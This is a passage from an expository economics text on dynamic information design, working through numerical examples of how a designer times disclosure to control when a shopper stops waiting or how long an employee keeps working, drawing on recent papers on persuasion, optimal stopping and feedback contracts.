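The proof applies a rule repeatedly to its own output. Suppose a firm at δ = 0.7 follows the rule "if you were going to wait, toss a coin, and on heads bet at once on x or y with equal probability". This rule dominates waiting, but the firm still waits half the time. Applying the rule twice reduces this to a quarter of the time, and applying it three times to an eighth. Each application can only raise the payoff further, and in the limit the firm never waits. In general, repeated application must remove all the probability from a dominated sequence. If probability kept returning to that sequence, the rule would leave some distribution of sequences unchanged, and so could not raise the average payoff under that distribution.

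As noted earlier, one rule can dominate every truly dominated sequence. The same argument shows that such a rule exists that also never uses any of those sequences as a replacement. An observer with this rule can discard all the impossible sequences together.

The reduction is largest in stopping problems, where the agent chooses in each period only whether to stop or continue. De Oliveira and Lamba report that the number of rules that may matter for Theorem 1 falls from potentially exponential in the number of periods T to exactly T. They attribute the proof to another companion paper, *Relevant deviation rules in rationalizing dynamic choices*.

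The result on branches suggests why the number is T. Suppose the sequence is to stop at date t. Removing an earlier branch means stopping at some date s before t whenever the agent would have continued past s, which gives t − 1 rules. Removing only the sequence itself means continuing to a later date or never stopping, which gives the other T + 1 − t rules, and a lottery over these rules may also be needed. For the CEO who pulls back, T and t are both 2, and the two rules are "never invest" and "continue instead of pulling back".

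This count applies when testing whether one particular sequence can occur at all. Testing a whole distribution may require rules aimed at several sequences at once, which is why the range of priors for the CEOs depended on all three obedience inequalities.

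## Stopping problems: using disclosure to control when someone acts

In a *stopping problem*, the agent decides at each date whether to wait or to act, and if she acts, what to do. Acting is final. Examples are the firm that could wait before betting on a technology and a jury hearing evidence. Before she stops, the agent can disobey only by stopping too early, so the designer has few deviations to prevent. This makes it possible to find the best disclosure policy as well as to test whether a given one is feasible.

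### Five days of waiting

A shopper has to choose between phone A and phone B. Only one suits her, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Her payoff is 1 if she buys the right phone and 0 if she buys the wrong one, minus 0.1 for each day she waits. A review site knows which phone is right and earns money for as long as she waits.

If she buys at once, she expects 0.5. If she waits, the best she can hope for is to buy the right phone for certain, which is worth 1 minus the cost of waiting. Write τ for the day on which she stops. She will start waiting only if

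1 − 0.1 E[τ] ≥ 0.5,

so her expected wait cannot exceed five days, whatever the site does.

The site can produce an average wait of five days by saying nothing until day 5 and then naming the right phone, or by naming it at a random time, at a constant rate of 1/5 per day. With the random policy, her expected remaining wait is five days however long she has already waited, so she is always just willing to continue. About 18% of shoppers would be told within the first day, and 14% would still be waiting after day 10.

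Which policy is better for the site depends on how it values a wait of t days:

| Value of t days to the site | Answer on day 5 | Answer at rate 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| t | 5 | 5 |
| √t | 2.24 | 1.98 |
| t² | 25 | 50 |

A site that earns the same amount every day is indifferent between the fixed date and the random one. A site with diminishing returns prefers the fixed date, because the gain from a longer wait does not make up for the loss from an equally likely shorter one. If later days are worth more than earlier ones, the site prefers the random date.

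The shopper's attitude to timing matters too. Suppose a wait of t days lowers her payoff by 0.02t², so each day is more annoying than the last. She is still willing to wait until day 5, which lowers her payoff by 0.5. But she now starts only if 0.02 E[τ²] ≤ 0.5, so the average of τ² cannot exceed 25, and the site in the bottom row cannot do better than the fixed date. In general, we can measure time by the shopper's loss from waiting and ask whether the site has diminishing returns on that scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo likewise describe the best way to hold attention in terms of the two parties' relative time preferences.

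Under both policies, the designer discloses nothing at first and then reveals everything. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that policies of this form can produce any distribution of stopping times that information can induce, so a designer who cares only about when the agent stops needs no others. The agent is more willing to wait if she will learn more when she stops, and withholding information until then makes quitting less attractive.

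### One constraint per date

A designer who also cares what the agent does may not want to reveal everything at the end. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong give a general method for this case in the June 2026 version of *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*. Let U(μ, t) be the agent's expected payoff if she stops at date t with belief μ and takes the action that is best at that belief. For the shopper, with μ as her probability that B is right,

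U(μ, t) = max{μ, 1 − μ} − 0.1t.

The designer's payoff from the same event is V(μ, t), which can depend on the action because μ determines what the agent does.

The method first merges every message after which the agent continues into a single message, "continue". Suppose the site's hints leave the shopper's belief in B at 0.6 or 0.4 after two days, with equal probability. If she quits then, the hints let her buy the right phone 60% of the time, rather than half the time without them. Merging the messages removes these hints, so it can only lower the value of quitting, but it leaves the average value of continuing unchanged because she will know just as much when she eventually stops. This works for any stopping problem of this type because U is convex in the belief, so an agent who can choose her action after learning something does at least as well, on average, as one who must choose before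 learning it.

What remains is a joint distribution f of the belief at which the agent stops and the date at which she does so. The average belief under f must equal the prior. At every date t, those told to continue must also be willing to:

E[U(μ, τ) | τ > t] ≥ U(μ̂ₜ, t), where μ̂ₜ = E[μ | τ > t].

The left side is the payoff that an agent who is still waiting expects from following the plan. The right side is the payoff she would expect from quitting at t, when all she knows is that she hasn't been told to stop. An agent who has been told to stop has no reason to go on, since waiting lowers her payoff and she will learn nothing more.

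The continuation constraint is the obedience condition from earlier sections, restricted to rules of the form "stop at t whenever you were going to continue past t". Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong prove that some disclosure policy can produce a given joint distribution of stopping beliefs and dates exactly when the average belief equals the prior and the constraint holds at every date. The designer therefore doesn't have to search over belief paths.

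### The price of patience

The designer now maximises E[V(μ, τ)] subject to one constraint per date. As in the linear programs, each constraint has a multiplier. The multiplier at date s is what the designer would gain if the agent were willing to continue at that date for one unit less of expected payoff. When the site earns 1 per day, only the constraint at the start has a positive multiplier. It equals 10, because an extra 0.1 of expected payoff makes the shopper willing to wait one more day.

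Let Λ(t) be the sum of these prices up to date t. An agent who stops at t had to be willing to wait at every earlier date, so promising her a higher payoff at t relaxes all the earlier constraints. Λ(t) is therefore the value to the designer of giving one more unit of payoff to an agent who stops at t. It can't fall over time, because no price is negative.

The recipe has three steps, and the site that values a wait at t² shows how they work.

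The first step is to write the Lagrangian, which adds to the designer's payoff the slack in each constraint multiplied by its price. An agent who stops at date t with belief μ contributes

L(μ, t) = V(μ, t) + Λ(t) U(μ, t) − ∫ Qₛ(μ) dΛ(s),

where the integral runs over dates s before t, including any price at the start, and Qₛ is the straight line that touches U(·, s) at the belief μ̂ₛ. The last term charges for the agent's option to quit at each date she has passed. If the site says nothing until it reveals the answer, the shopper's belief while she waits is one half, and by symmetry the line is flat, at 0.5 − 0.1s.

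The second step is to find Λ. Suppose the best plan reveals the answer at random dates. Every date must then be equally good for the designer, so L must be the same for a fully informed shopper at every t. With V = t² and U = 1 − 0.1t, setting the derivative of L to zero gives

Λ′(t) = 0.2Λ(t) − 4t.

This differential equation has many solutions. Those that start below 100 eventually fall, which prices cannot do, and those that start above 100 give too high a value for the site's problem. That leaves Λ(t) = 100 + 20t. The price of patience rises over time because the site puts more weight on later days.

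In the third step, the designer *concavifies* L by finding the lowest flat surface that lies on or above L at every belief and date. The agent should stop only where this surface touches L. Here L is V-shaped in the belief at each date, with both ends at a height of 50. A horizontal surface at 50 therefore touches L at every date, but only where the agent is certain. The site therefore cannot earn more than 50, which is what it earns with the constant rate of 1/5.

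For the site that values a wait of t days at √t, only the constraint at the start has a positive Lagrange multiplier, about 2.24. The ends of the V then have height √t + 2.24 × (0.5 − 0.1t), which is greatest on day 5. The surface touches L only on that day, so the fixed date is optimal.

### Persuading all at once

Suppose the site earns a commission v if the shopper buys B, on top of k for each day she waits. It now has a reason not to inform her fully. Koh and Sanguanmoo study designers who care about both what the agent does and when, and identify conditions under which such designers do best by persuading the agent all at once.

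To see why, take any plan the shopper is willing to follow in the site's problem, and let T be her average wait. Suppose the site instead discloses nothing until day T and then gives her the same final beliefs with the same probabilities. She buys each phone as often as before and has the same expected cost, so she is still willing to start. Continuing becomes more attractive as day T approaches. The site's payoff is unchanged because it is the sum of a part that depends on the purchase and a part that is linear in time. If the site instead has diminishing returns to time, it strictly prefers the new plan whenever the old plan's timing was random.

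The site therefore only has to decide how much to reveal, and when. Each extra day of average waiting lowers the probability that she buys B by at least 0.1, because she will wait longer only if she expects to avoid more mistakes, and the site loses least by correcting purchases of B when A is right. If v is more than 10k, the site should let her buy B immediately, which she is willing to do when the phones seem equally good. If v is less than 10k, it should reveal everything on day 5.

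### News that favours the other side

The argument fails if the value of a sale depends on how long the shopper waited. Suppose the maker of phone B pays the site 1 for each day a shopper spent there, but only if she buys B. Full disclosure on day 5 then earns the site 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average.

The site can earn more by announcing only that A is right. If A is right, it makes the announcement at a random time, chosen so that a shopper who has heard nothing has a 10% chance per day of hearing it. The longer she hears nothing, the more likely she thinks it is that B is right, so she would buy B if she quit. Another day costs her 0.1 and brings a 10% chance of avoiding a mistake that costs 1, so she is just willing to wait. After 6.9 days the site has announced every case in which A is right, and anyone still waiting buys B.

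The average wait is still five days, but the people who buy B now wait longest. The site earns 0.5 × 6.93 = 3.47. If it announced only that B is right, buyers of B would leave after 3.07 days on average, and the site would earn 1.53.

The site could also tell shoppers to stop sooner. If it stopped making announcements on day 3, 74% of shoppers would buy B, about a third of them by mistake. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong find that when persuasion ends depends on how much the designer gains from her preferred action. If that gain is very large relative to any gain from delay, the best policy approaches Kamenica and Gentzkow's one-period solution, in which the judge ends up either certain of innocence or just willing to convict.

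More generally, persuasion and delay are *complements* if the designer's gain from her preferred action grows with time, and *substitutes* if it shrinks. With complements, she gradually releases conclusive news in favour of the other action, so that her preferred action is taken only after a long wait. With substitutes, she releases conclusive news in favour of her preferred action, and those who never hear it stop late and take the other action. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong prove that, with two states and two actions, this distinction determines which action the news favours whenever the designer has diminishing returns to delay, except in some corner cases where part of the policy is absent.

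Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction. If publicity makes a conviction more valuable as the trial goes on, he should look for proof of innocence and take the conviction if he finds none. If delay might produce a plea bargain, he should look for proof of guilt instead.

### A widening range of disclosure

With more than two states, the designer also has to choose which ones to reveal first. In another of the paper's applications, an investor who discounts the future chooses when to invest in either a safe asset that returns 1/2 or a risky one that returns θ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the economy. A central bank can disclose θ through stress tests, and wants her to invest late if θ is above some threshold and early if it is below. Both parties' payoffs depend on the investor's belief only through the average value of θ, which makes this a *linear*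 persuasion problem.

To get investors to wait when the economy is strong, the bank has to leave them thinking that the economy might be very weak. If the bank told them to wait only when the economy was strong, they would infer that it was strong, have nothing left to learn, and invest immediately.

The optimal policy at each date reveals θ only if it lies between a lower limit α(t) and an upper limit β(t). Over time, α(t) falls and β(t) rises. An investor who has heard nothing knows that θ is in one of the two tails. Two conditions determine the limits. First, the average of θ in the tails must equal β(t), so news about a strong economy is never better than she expected. Second, she must be indifferent between investing now and waiting a moment longer, so the loss from discounting must equal the chance of learning that θ is low times what she saves by knowing.

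Suppose every value of θ is equally likely, the bank's threshold is 0.8, and the investor discounts at 5% a year. The paper's equations then imply that the bank starts by revealing any θ between about 0.025 and 0.8. If the bank reveals nothing, there is still about an 11% chance that the economy is extremely weak, and the investor waits to rule this out. After a year the range has widened to about 0.01 to 0.87, and after about two and a half years the bank has revealed everything.

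In *Research Statement*, Koh suggests that such policies could explain why companies reaffirm their earnings guidance and why central banks publish fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong also point to the US Federal Reserve, which published no economic projections in March 2020. This evidence is suggestive at best. In the model, the central bank can learn the state whenever it wants and chooses to hide extreme values, but a real central bank facing a pandemic may publish nothing because it doesn't know the state.

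### Why the designer may want to break her promise

So far the designer has had to keep to the plan announced at the start, but the review site would be tempted to break it. Suppose it has promised an answer on day 5, and the shopper has waited three days. The answer is still worth 0.5 to her, and the remaining wait will cost only 0.2. The site could postpone the answer to day 8, and she would be willing to stay, because the three days she has already waited are a sunk cost. If she expected the site to keep doing this, she would never start waiting.

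The problem is the gap of 0.3 between what the answer is worth to her and what she still has to pay for it. A designer who can't commit needs to close this gap without ending the wait, and she can do so by giving away part of the answer on the way. Suppose the site publishes a partial result each day, with the following effects:

| Day | Belief in the favourite | Value of the full answer | Cost of waiting until day 5 | Chance that the favourite has just changed |
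|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/10 |

The first result is equally likely to make A or B the favourite. Each later result usually strengthens the favourite but sometimes reverses it, and these changes balance so that the average belief stays the same. A shopper whose belief is 0.6 on day 1 moves to 0.7 with probability 3/4 and to 0.3 with probability 1/4, which averages to 0.6.

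After each day's result, the shopper is indifferent between buying the favourite and waiting until day 5. On day 3 the rest of the answer is worth only 0.2 to her, so no new plan could make her wait more than two more days on average. The original plan already gives the site those two days, so a site with diminishing returns has no reason to change it. Just before publishing a result, the site could still gain up to one extra day by holding it back, but it can make this gain as small as it likes by publishing smaller results more often.

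Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong call this back-and-forth *suspense*. A designer who can commit does not need it, because silence until day 5 leads to the same purchases on the same day. Its purpose is to use up the agent's surplus as the remaining wait gets shorter.

Under the constant-rate policy, the shopper always expects five more days and is always indifferent, so there is no surplus to use up. Hébert and Zhong (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Engagement Maximization* for a user who can process only a limited amount of information at a time. The platform in their model sends rare but decisive signals, and until one arrives, the user stays as uncertain as she was at the start. The platform earns as much without commitment as with it.

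Whether suspense is useful therefore depends on attitudes to timing. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong prove that if both parties' payoffs are convex in time, at least one of them strictly, the continuation constraint binds at every date before the last possible stop, which leaves no room for suspense. If only the agent's payoff is strictly convex, the result also requires that the designer value delay. If both payoffs are strictly concave and nobody stops at the start, there is a quiet period during which an impatient agent builds up a surplus, and a designer without commitment has to fill that period with suspense. All stopping then happens within a limited window, which shrinks to a single date if neither party's attitude to time depends on the agent's belief. Both theorems restrict the agent's attitude to time as well as the designer's, as the example of the shopper with rising costs suggests,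 although Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong sometimes summarise the results as depending on the designer's alone.

### When promises enforce themselves

In general, suitable interim messages can make the best plan with commitment self-enforcing. The designer picks a new experiment each period and can promise only to report its result honestly. Even so, the plan's outcome can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither party ever gains by departing from their strategy.

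*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* credits the proof to "Koh et al. (2026)", the latest version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Attention Capture*, now coauthored with Zhong. In October 2025 Koh described the result as part of *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, so it may appear in older drafts of that paper. Koh notes that the result holds even for designers who care about actions and states, and that it disproves a conjecture of Ely and Szydlowski, in whose model a worker decides when to quit a task.

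Koh reports the stronger result that a designer who wants only attention doesn't need to be able to promise honest reporting either. This is plausible for the review site. If it earns the same whichever phone the shopper buys, and the expected remaining wait is the same whichever phone is the favourite, it has nothing to gain by lying about which one is ahead.

A shopper might also leave and come back on day 5, if she loses 0.1 a day from paying attention to the site rather than from waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo prevent this by making later messages impossible to interpret without the earlier ones. For example, the site could show her one coin toss a day for four days. On day 5 it would name the right phone if the number of heads was even and the wrong phone if it was odd. A shopper who missed even one toss would learn nothing from the announcement.

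These results require an agent who would leave as soon as she expects no more news. But once the CEO in the contractor example has made the first payment, she would make the second even without news, so the contractor's promise to inform her was useless unless it was binding.

Earlier work had found that commitment matters in some stopping problems. In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) studied a designer who wants a worker to keep working and controls when she hears that an email has arrived. The state changes over time. The worker responds to her current belief without looking ahead, so a promise of later news has no effect on her. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) let the decision-maker look ahead. In one example, a drug company runs clinical trials that inform a regulator's decision. If the company wants the regulator to wait, its best plan with commitment is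 to promise full disclosure after a delay. Without commitment, the regulator believes this promise only if the company's bias is small. A company with a larger bias releases information in small amounts, which delays the decision with some probability.

If the company instead wants an early decision, it would like to promise to keep quiet, but it can't resist disclosing and ends up worse off. This is consistent with the later result because, in their model, public news about market size keeps arriving, which gives the decision-maker a reason to wait that the company does not control.

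The self-enforcing plans also rely on information taking no time or effort to produce or absorb. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) assumes that it takes both, and that neither side can commit. Persuasion can then fail completely, because a listener who expects to learn nothing worthwhile leaves, and a speaker who expects her to leave has no reason to produce information. If the effort required is small enough, however, there are also equilibria close to the speaker's ideal, close to full disclosure, and in between. Which one arises depends on what the listener expects.

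## Effort problems: keeping someone at work by timing what they learn

Waiting gave the shopper only an answer, which the review site could always postpone. Effort on a task is different because each hour of work brings the employee closer to finishing, regardless of what she is told. A manager who knows how long the task will take can therefore wait to reveal that it is long until the employee has done so much that she would rather finish than stop.

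### A task that may need a second round

De Oliveira and Lamba study the smallest problem of this kind. Suppose an employee is writing a report for a client. Each round of work costs her c, and she earns R if the client accepts the report. An easy client accepts the first draft, while a hard one accepts only a second. Her payoffs are:

| | No effort | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 0 | −c | R − 2c |
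| Easy task | 0 | R − c | R − 2c |

The reward is worth one round of work but not two, so c < R < 2c. The manager knows the client. The employee does not, and she cannot tell from her own draft whether it is good enough. (De Oliveira and Lamba's text says that the effort costs the manager c, but their table charges it to the employee, and the argument needs it to.)

"No effort" apparently dominates "two rounds", since R − 2c is negative in both states. As with the CEO who pulled back, the employee may still end up working two rounds if she learns something on the way, but bad news makes her continue, whereas it made the CEO stop. If she hears after finishing a first draft that the client is hard, she knows that one more round, at a cost of c, will earn her R. If she hears that the client is easy, she can stop.

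How often can a manager get two rounds out of her if the prior is free? Consider the deviation rule "never start". If she was going to work two rounds, it saves her 2c − R in either state. If she was going to work one round, it does worst when the task is easy, where it costs her R − c. Let a share γ of employees work two rounds and the rest work one. The average worst-case gain is

γ(2c − R) − (1 − γ)(R − c) = γc − (R − c),

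which is positive when γ exceeds (R − c)/c. By Theorem 3, no information can produce a larger share.

This ceiling is reached if the task is hard with probability (R − c)/c and the manager says nothing before the first round, then reveals the difficulty after it. An employee who starts will earn R whether the task is easy or hard. She spends effort c in the first round and another c if the task is hard, so her expected gain from starting is R − c − c × (R − c)/c = 0, and she is just willing to start. She then works a second round whenever the task is hard.

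With R = 3 and c = 2, the ceiling is one half, because for every employee who loses 1 by working two rounds, there has to be another who gains 1 by finishing in one.

### When the manager cannot choose the odds

A manager usually has to take the mix of clients as he finds it. De Oliveira and Lamba's paper solves this example, too, only with a free prior. The fixed-prior solution below is a new calculation from the obedience conditions, like the one for the CEO. Let h be the prior probability that the task is hard. Write O for the probability of one round and T for the probability of two, with a subscript H or E for a hard or an easy task. Two obedience conditions set the limits:

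- "Stop after one round instead of two" gains c if the task is easy and loses R − c if it is hard, so obedience requires cT_E ≤ (R − c)T_H.
- "Never start" requires (2c − R)(T_H + T_E) + cO_H ≤ (R − c)O_E.

Let T = T_H + T_E. Since T_H cannot exceed h, the stopping condition implies that T is at most h + h(R − c)/c = hR/c. The other condition limits T through O_E, which compensates for everyone's second rounds. O_E cannot exceed 1 − T, which gives T ≤ (R − c)/c, the ceiling from the free-prior problem. O_E also cannot exceed 1 − h, which gives T ≤ (1 − h)(R − c)/(2c − R).

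When h is at most (R − c)/c, the ceiling is therefore the smaller of hR/c and (R − c)/c. When h is larger, the ceiling is (1 − h)(R − c)/(2c − R). For R = 3 and c = 2, these policies reach it:

| Probability h of a hard task | Highest T | Before the first round | After the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | 1.5h | Say nothing | If the task is easy, say so with probability 1 − h/(2 − 2h) |
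| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 | Say nothing | If the task is easy, say so with probability 1/(2 − 2h) |
| Above 1/2 | 1 − h | If the task is hard, say so with probability (2h − 1)/h | Reveal the difficulty |

In the top two rows, an employee who hears nothing after the first round works a second one.

Take h = 0.4. Four policies then have very different results:

| Policy | Probability of two rounds | Probability that the task gets done | Employee's expected payoff |
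|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Immediate disclosure | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full disclosure after round one | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The policy that maximises T | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Without disclosure, one round is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 and two rounds are worth −1, so the employee does nothing. If she learns the difficulty before she starts, she does the easy tasks and refuses the hard ones. If the manager promises to tell her after the first round, starting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, so she starts and finishes every task.

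That policy leaves her with a surplus of 0.2, so the manager can get more work from her by hiding some of the good news. When the task is easy, he tells her so only five-sixths of the time. If he says nothing, the task is hard with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Stopping is then worth 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.4 and continuing is worth −1, so she continues. Overall, in one case out of ten, she writes a second draft for a client who would have accepted the first.

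The extra work produces nothing for the client. A manager who bills by the hour has reason to prefer the last policy to full disclosure after round one, but one who cares only about finished tasks does not. Under the last policy, the worker's expected cost of effort is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which equals the reward. No policy can raise it further, because she would not start a task if she expected its cost to exceed the reward.

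### Why some hard tasks come out at the start

Now let h = 0.6. Promising to reveal the difficulty after round one is no longer enough, because starting would be worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. Hiding good news would make starting worth even less. As with a pessimistic CEO, the manager therefore has to give some bad news at the start, by admitting that some of the hard tasks are hard.

The manager admits that a task is hard for a third of the hard tasks. With probability 0.2, the employee hears that the task is hard and does nothing. Otherwise, the task is hard with probability 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the promise of later news makes her just willing to start. She works two rounds with probability 0.4. The manager gives up a third of the hard tasks but gets the rest done, along with all the easy ones.

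If he admitted to fewer hard tasks, she would refuse every task he was silent about, and admitting to more would lose him hard tasks that she would have finished. At h = 0.9, he has to admit to eight-ninths of the hard tasks, and she works two rounds only 10% of the time.

Commitment matters here too. Suppose again that h = 0.4, but the manager can choose what to disclose after round one only when the time comes. By then the employee has already put in the first round of effort, so he no longer has to leave her enough good outcomes to make starting worthwhile. He would announce good news in only two-thirds of the easy cases, which would raise the probability of a second round from 0.5 to 0.6. An employee who foresaw this would expect to lose 0.2 and would not start. The best he can do is admit at the outset that the task is hard in a quarter of the hard cases. When he makes no such admission,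 she is optimistic enough to start even though she knows what he will do later. This gets him two rounds with probability 0.45, compared with 0.5 under commitment. In some stopping problems, reassuring messages make promises self-enforcing, but they can't close the gap here because he can't send any in the middle of a round.

### Moving the goalposts

Ely and Szydlowski study the problem with continuous effort. The difficulty of the task is how long the agent has to work, and the principal knows it. The agent faces a fixed cost of effort and a lump-sum reward, and the principal wants him to work longer. She sees whether he is working but cannot control his pay, so she can influence him only through information.

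Suppose, for example, that nobody discounts the future. A task takes six weeks if it is easy and ten if it is hard, and the agent values the reward at eight weeks of effort. He would accept a task he knew was easy and refuse one he knew was hard. If he learned after one week of work that the task was hard, he would quit, because nine weeks would remain. After two weeks, a hard task has only eight weeks left. From then on it is *within reach*, meaning he would finish it even if he knew it was hard.

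So the principal must wait until at least week 2 to reveal that the task is hard. She can wait until week 6 without making the agent work longer than the task requires. If hard and easy tasks are equally likely, the agent expects to work eight weeks for a reward worth eight weeks of work, so he is only just willing to start.

If the task is hard with probability 0.7, the agent expects to work 8.8 weeks and refuses to start. For an agent this pessimistic, Ely and Szydlowski's optimal mechanism combines the late news with an initial disclosure that makes him willing to begin. In the example, when the task is hard, the principal tells him so at the start with probability four-sevenths. Half of the remaining tasks are hard, and the agent completes them all. The manager used the same policy at h = 0.6.

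A more optimistic agent does not need the initial disclosure. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022), which studies a related problem, notes that Ely and Szydlowski also describe a policy called "leading on", in which promising news about completion is enough to get the agent to work. Suppose that only 30% of tasks are hard. If the principal promises news at week 6, the agent expects to work 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2 weeks, which leaves him a surplus of 0.8 weeks. She can use up this surplus by delaying the news until a little after week 7. An agent with an easy task then works for more than a week after finishing it.

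He is willing to do this because he doesn't know that he has finished. At week 6, quitting would give him a 70% chance of the reward, worth 5.6. Staying guarantees the reward but takes about two more weeks of work on average, so it is worth 6.

### What sunk effort does

An agent who works ten weeks for a reward worth eight weeks of work isn't committing the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because one has already spent a lot on it. At week 6, he compares the four weeks of work that remain with a reward worth eight. The six weeks he has already worked matter only because they have shortened the task.

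This also limits what the principal can achieve. Suppose a hard task takes fifteen weeks instead of ten, while an easy one still takes six. At week 6, a hard task has nine weeks left, which is more effort than the reward is worth. No disclosure policy will get the agent to week 15, even one that keeps him uncertain for longer. The deviation rule "stop at week 6 whenever you were going to work longer" shows why. If he was going to stop before week 15, the extra weeks would earn him nothing. If he was going to reach week 15, the rule saves him at least nine weeks of effort and loses him at most a reward worth eight weeks of effort. Every plan to work past week 6 is therefore truly dominated.

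An intermediate difficulty can remove the obstacle. Suppose the task takes six weeks with probability 0.7, eleven with probability 0.2 and fifteen with probability 0.1, and the principal promises to say at weeks 6 and 11 whether the agent has finished:

| Date | What the agent knows | Expected weeks still to work |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The task may take 6, 11 or 15 weeks | 7.9 |
| Week 6 | It will take 11 or 15 | 6.3 |
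| Week 11 | It will take 15 | 4 |

He never quits because the remaining work he expects is always less than the eight weeks of work the reward is worth to him. Yet one time in ten, he works fifteen weeks for that reward. He continues past week 6 because he hopes to finish at week 11, and if he hasn't finished by then, only four weeks remain.

In general, a principal can induce an agent to work for a given length of time, under some prior, if each possible finishing point is less than one reward's worth of effort beyond the one before. If a gap is larger, stopping before it truly dominates every plan to cross it. So there is no fixed limit on how far an agent's effort can exceed the reward, but there is a limit on how often this happens, since average effort cannot exceed the reward.

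### One announcement or several

In the effort problems so far, the principal had to spread out her disclosures because the hard task became acceptable only after some work. When past effort does not bring the reward closer, a single announcement at the start may work just as well, depending on the two parties' patience and on what the agent would come to believe if told nothing.

To see the effect of patience, consider a freelancer who can work for a client on each of two days. A day's work costs him 1. It earns him 2 if the client is solvent and nothing otherwise, but he finds out only when the bills fall due, after both days. An agency wants him to work and knows whether the client is solvent. He initially puts the probability that the client is solvent at 0.4, and he works if he puts it at one half or more.

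With a single announcement, the agency does best to recommend every solvent client and two-thirds of the insolvent ones. A recommendation then means that the client is solvent with probability 0.4/0.8, and he works on both days. Alternatively, the agency can say nothing on the first day and promise to recommend, before the second, every solvent client and a third of the insolvent ones. He expects to lose 0.2 on the first day and to gain 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 on the second, so he is just willing to start:

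| | Works on day 1 | Works on day 2 | Expected days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One announcement at the start | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| A promise to recommend on day 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The totals are equal because he breaks even under either policy and always works for solvent clients. If the agency and the freelancer are equally patient, the agency gains nothing from the delay. If the agency values the second day at 90% of the first and he values them equally, the promise is worth 1.54 to the agency and the single announcement 1.52. An agency more patient than the freelancer would like him to work more on the second day instead. It cannot achieve this, because on the second day he would no longer be expecting anything that could make up for the likely loss. In stationary problems like this one, where only the designer's messages change the agent's belief, gradual disclosure is better exactly when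 the designer is less patient than the agent.

The result changes if agents would become discouraged on their own. Suppose an engineer can look for a solution on each of two days, at a cost of 1 per day. If the problem is solvable, each day's search succeeds with probability one half. If it is not, the search always fails. A success is worth 4 to her, and she initially thinks there is a one-half chance that the problem is solvable. The first day's search is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1, which equals its cost. After a failure, her belief that the problem is solvable falls to one third, and she gives up.

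To keep her searching for two days with a single announcement, her manager has to raise her belief to two-thirds at the start, so that it is still one half after a failure. He can do this with probability at most 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75. She then searches on the first day with probability 0.75 and on the second with probability 0.5.

The manager does better by saying nothing until she has failed once and then, if the problem is insoluble, telling her so with probability 0.5. If he doesn't tell her it is insoluble, her belief returns to one half and she keeps searching. She now searches on the first day for certain, and on the second day with probability 0.5 as before. The manager is better off however patient either of them is, because he no longer has to reveal at the start that some problems are insoluble when she would have been willing to spend a day on them.

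### When the employer also sets the pay

So far the reward has been fixed. An employer who can also choose the pay has to weigh pay against disclosure, because what the employee doesn't know affects how much she needs to be paid. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025) solve a problem of this kind in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*. In their model effort is also hidden, so the employee can take a break unnoticed.

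The only measure of an employee's performance is a single success, which arrives at random while she works and which only her employer sees. The employer promises a reward that depends on when the success arrives, and decides what to tell her along the way. He values her effort even after the success, but she has no reason to keep working once she knows she has earned the reward, so he gains something by not telling her the success has arrived.

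The optimal contract begins with a *silent phase*, in which she works without any feedback. It ends with a *full-transparency phase*, in which she knows at all times whether she has succeeded and stops as soon as she has.

An employee who isn't told whether she has succeeded needs a larger reward to keep working than one who knows she hasn't. Suppose a success arrives at a rate of 10% per day of work, and a day's work has a disutility of 1/3. If she knows that she has not yet succeeded, a reward of (1/3)/0.1 = 3.33 is enough to keep her working. If she has worked until day 10 without being told anything, there is a 63% chance that she has already succeeded and that day's effort is useless to her. The chance that her first success arrives on that day is only about 3.7%, so the reward has to be about 9.

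If the employer raised the reward only for late successes, the employee would pause in the early days and succeed later, when success pays more. To prevent this, the employer must raise the earlier rewards as well, which Ely and colleagues call *backward compounding*. The silence comes first because silence on day 10 raises the reward the employer must give for every success up to day 10, while silence on day 1 affects only that day's reward.

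Their formula for the lowest reward that prevents pauses makes it possible to work out the best contract in the example. Let a day's work be worth 1 to the employer, and let the project last at most 20 days. The best silent phase then lasts 6.9 days, by which time the chance that she has succeeded is one half. A success during the silence pays 6.67 and a later one pays 3.33:

| Contract | Expected days of work | Expected pay | Employer's net gain |
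|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback throughout | 8.6 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Silence throughout, ending at the best date (day 11) | 11.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Silence for 6.9 days, then full feedback | 10.6 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The combination gets almost as much work as complete silence for about two-thirds of the pay. Its advantage over full feedback is small and depends on the cost of effort. With a constant success rate, the best silent phase gets shorter as this cost rises, and it disappears when a day's work costs the employee half of what it is worth to the employer.

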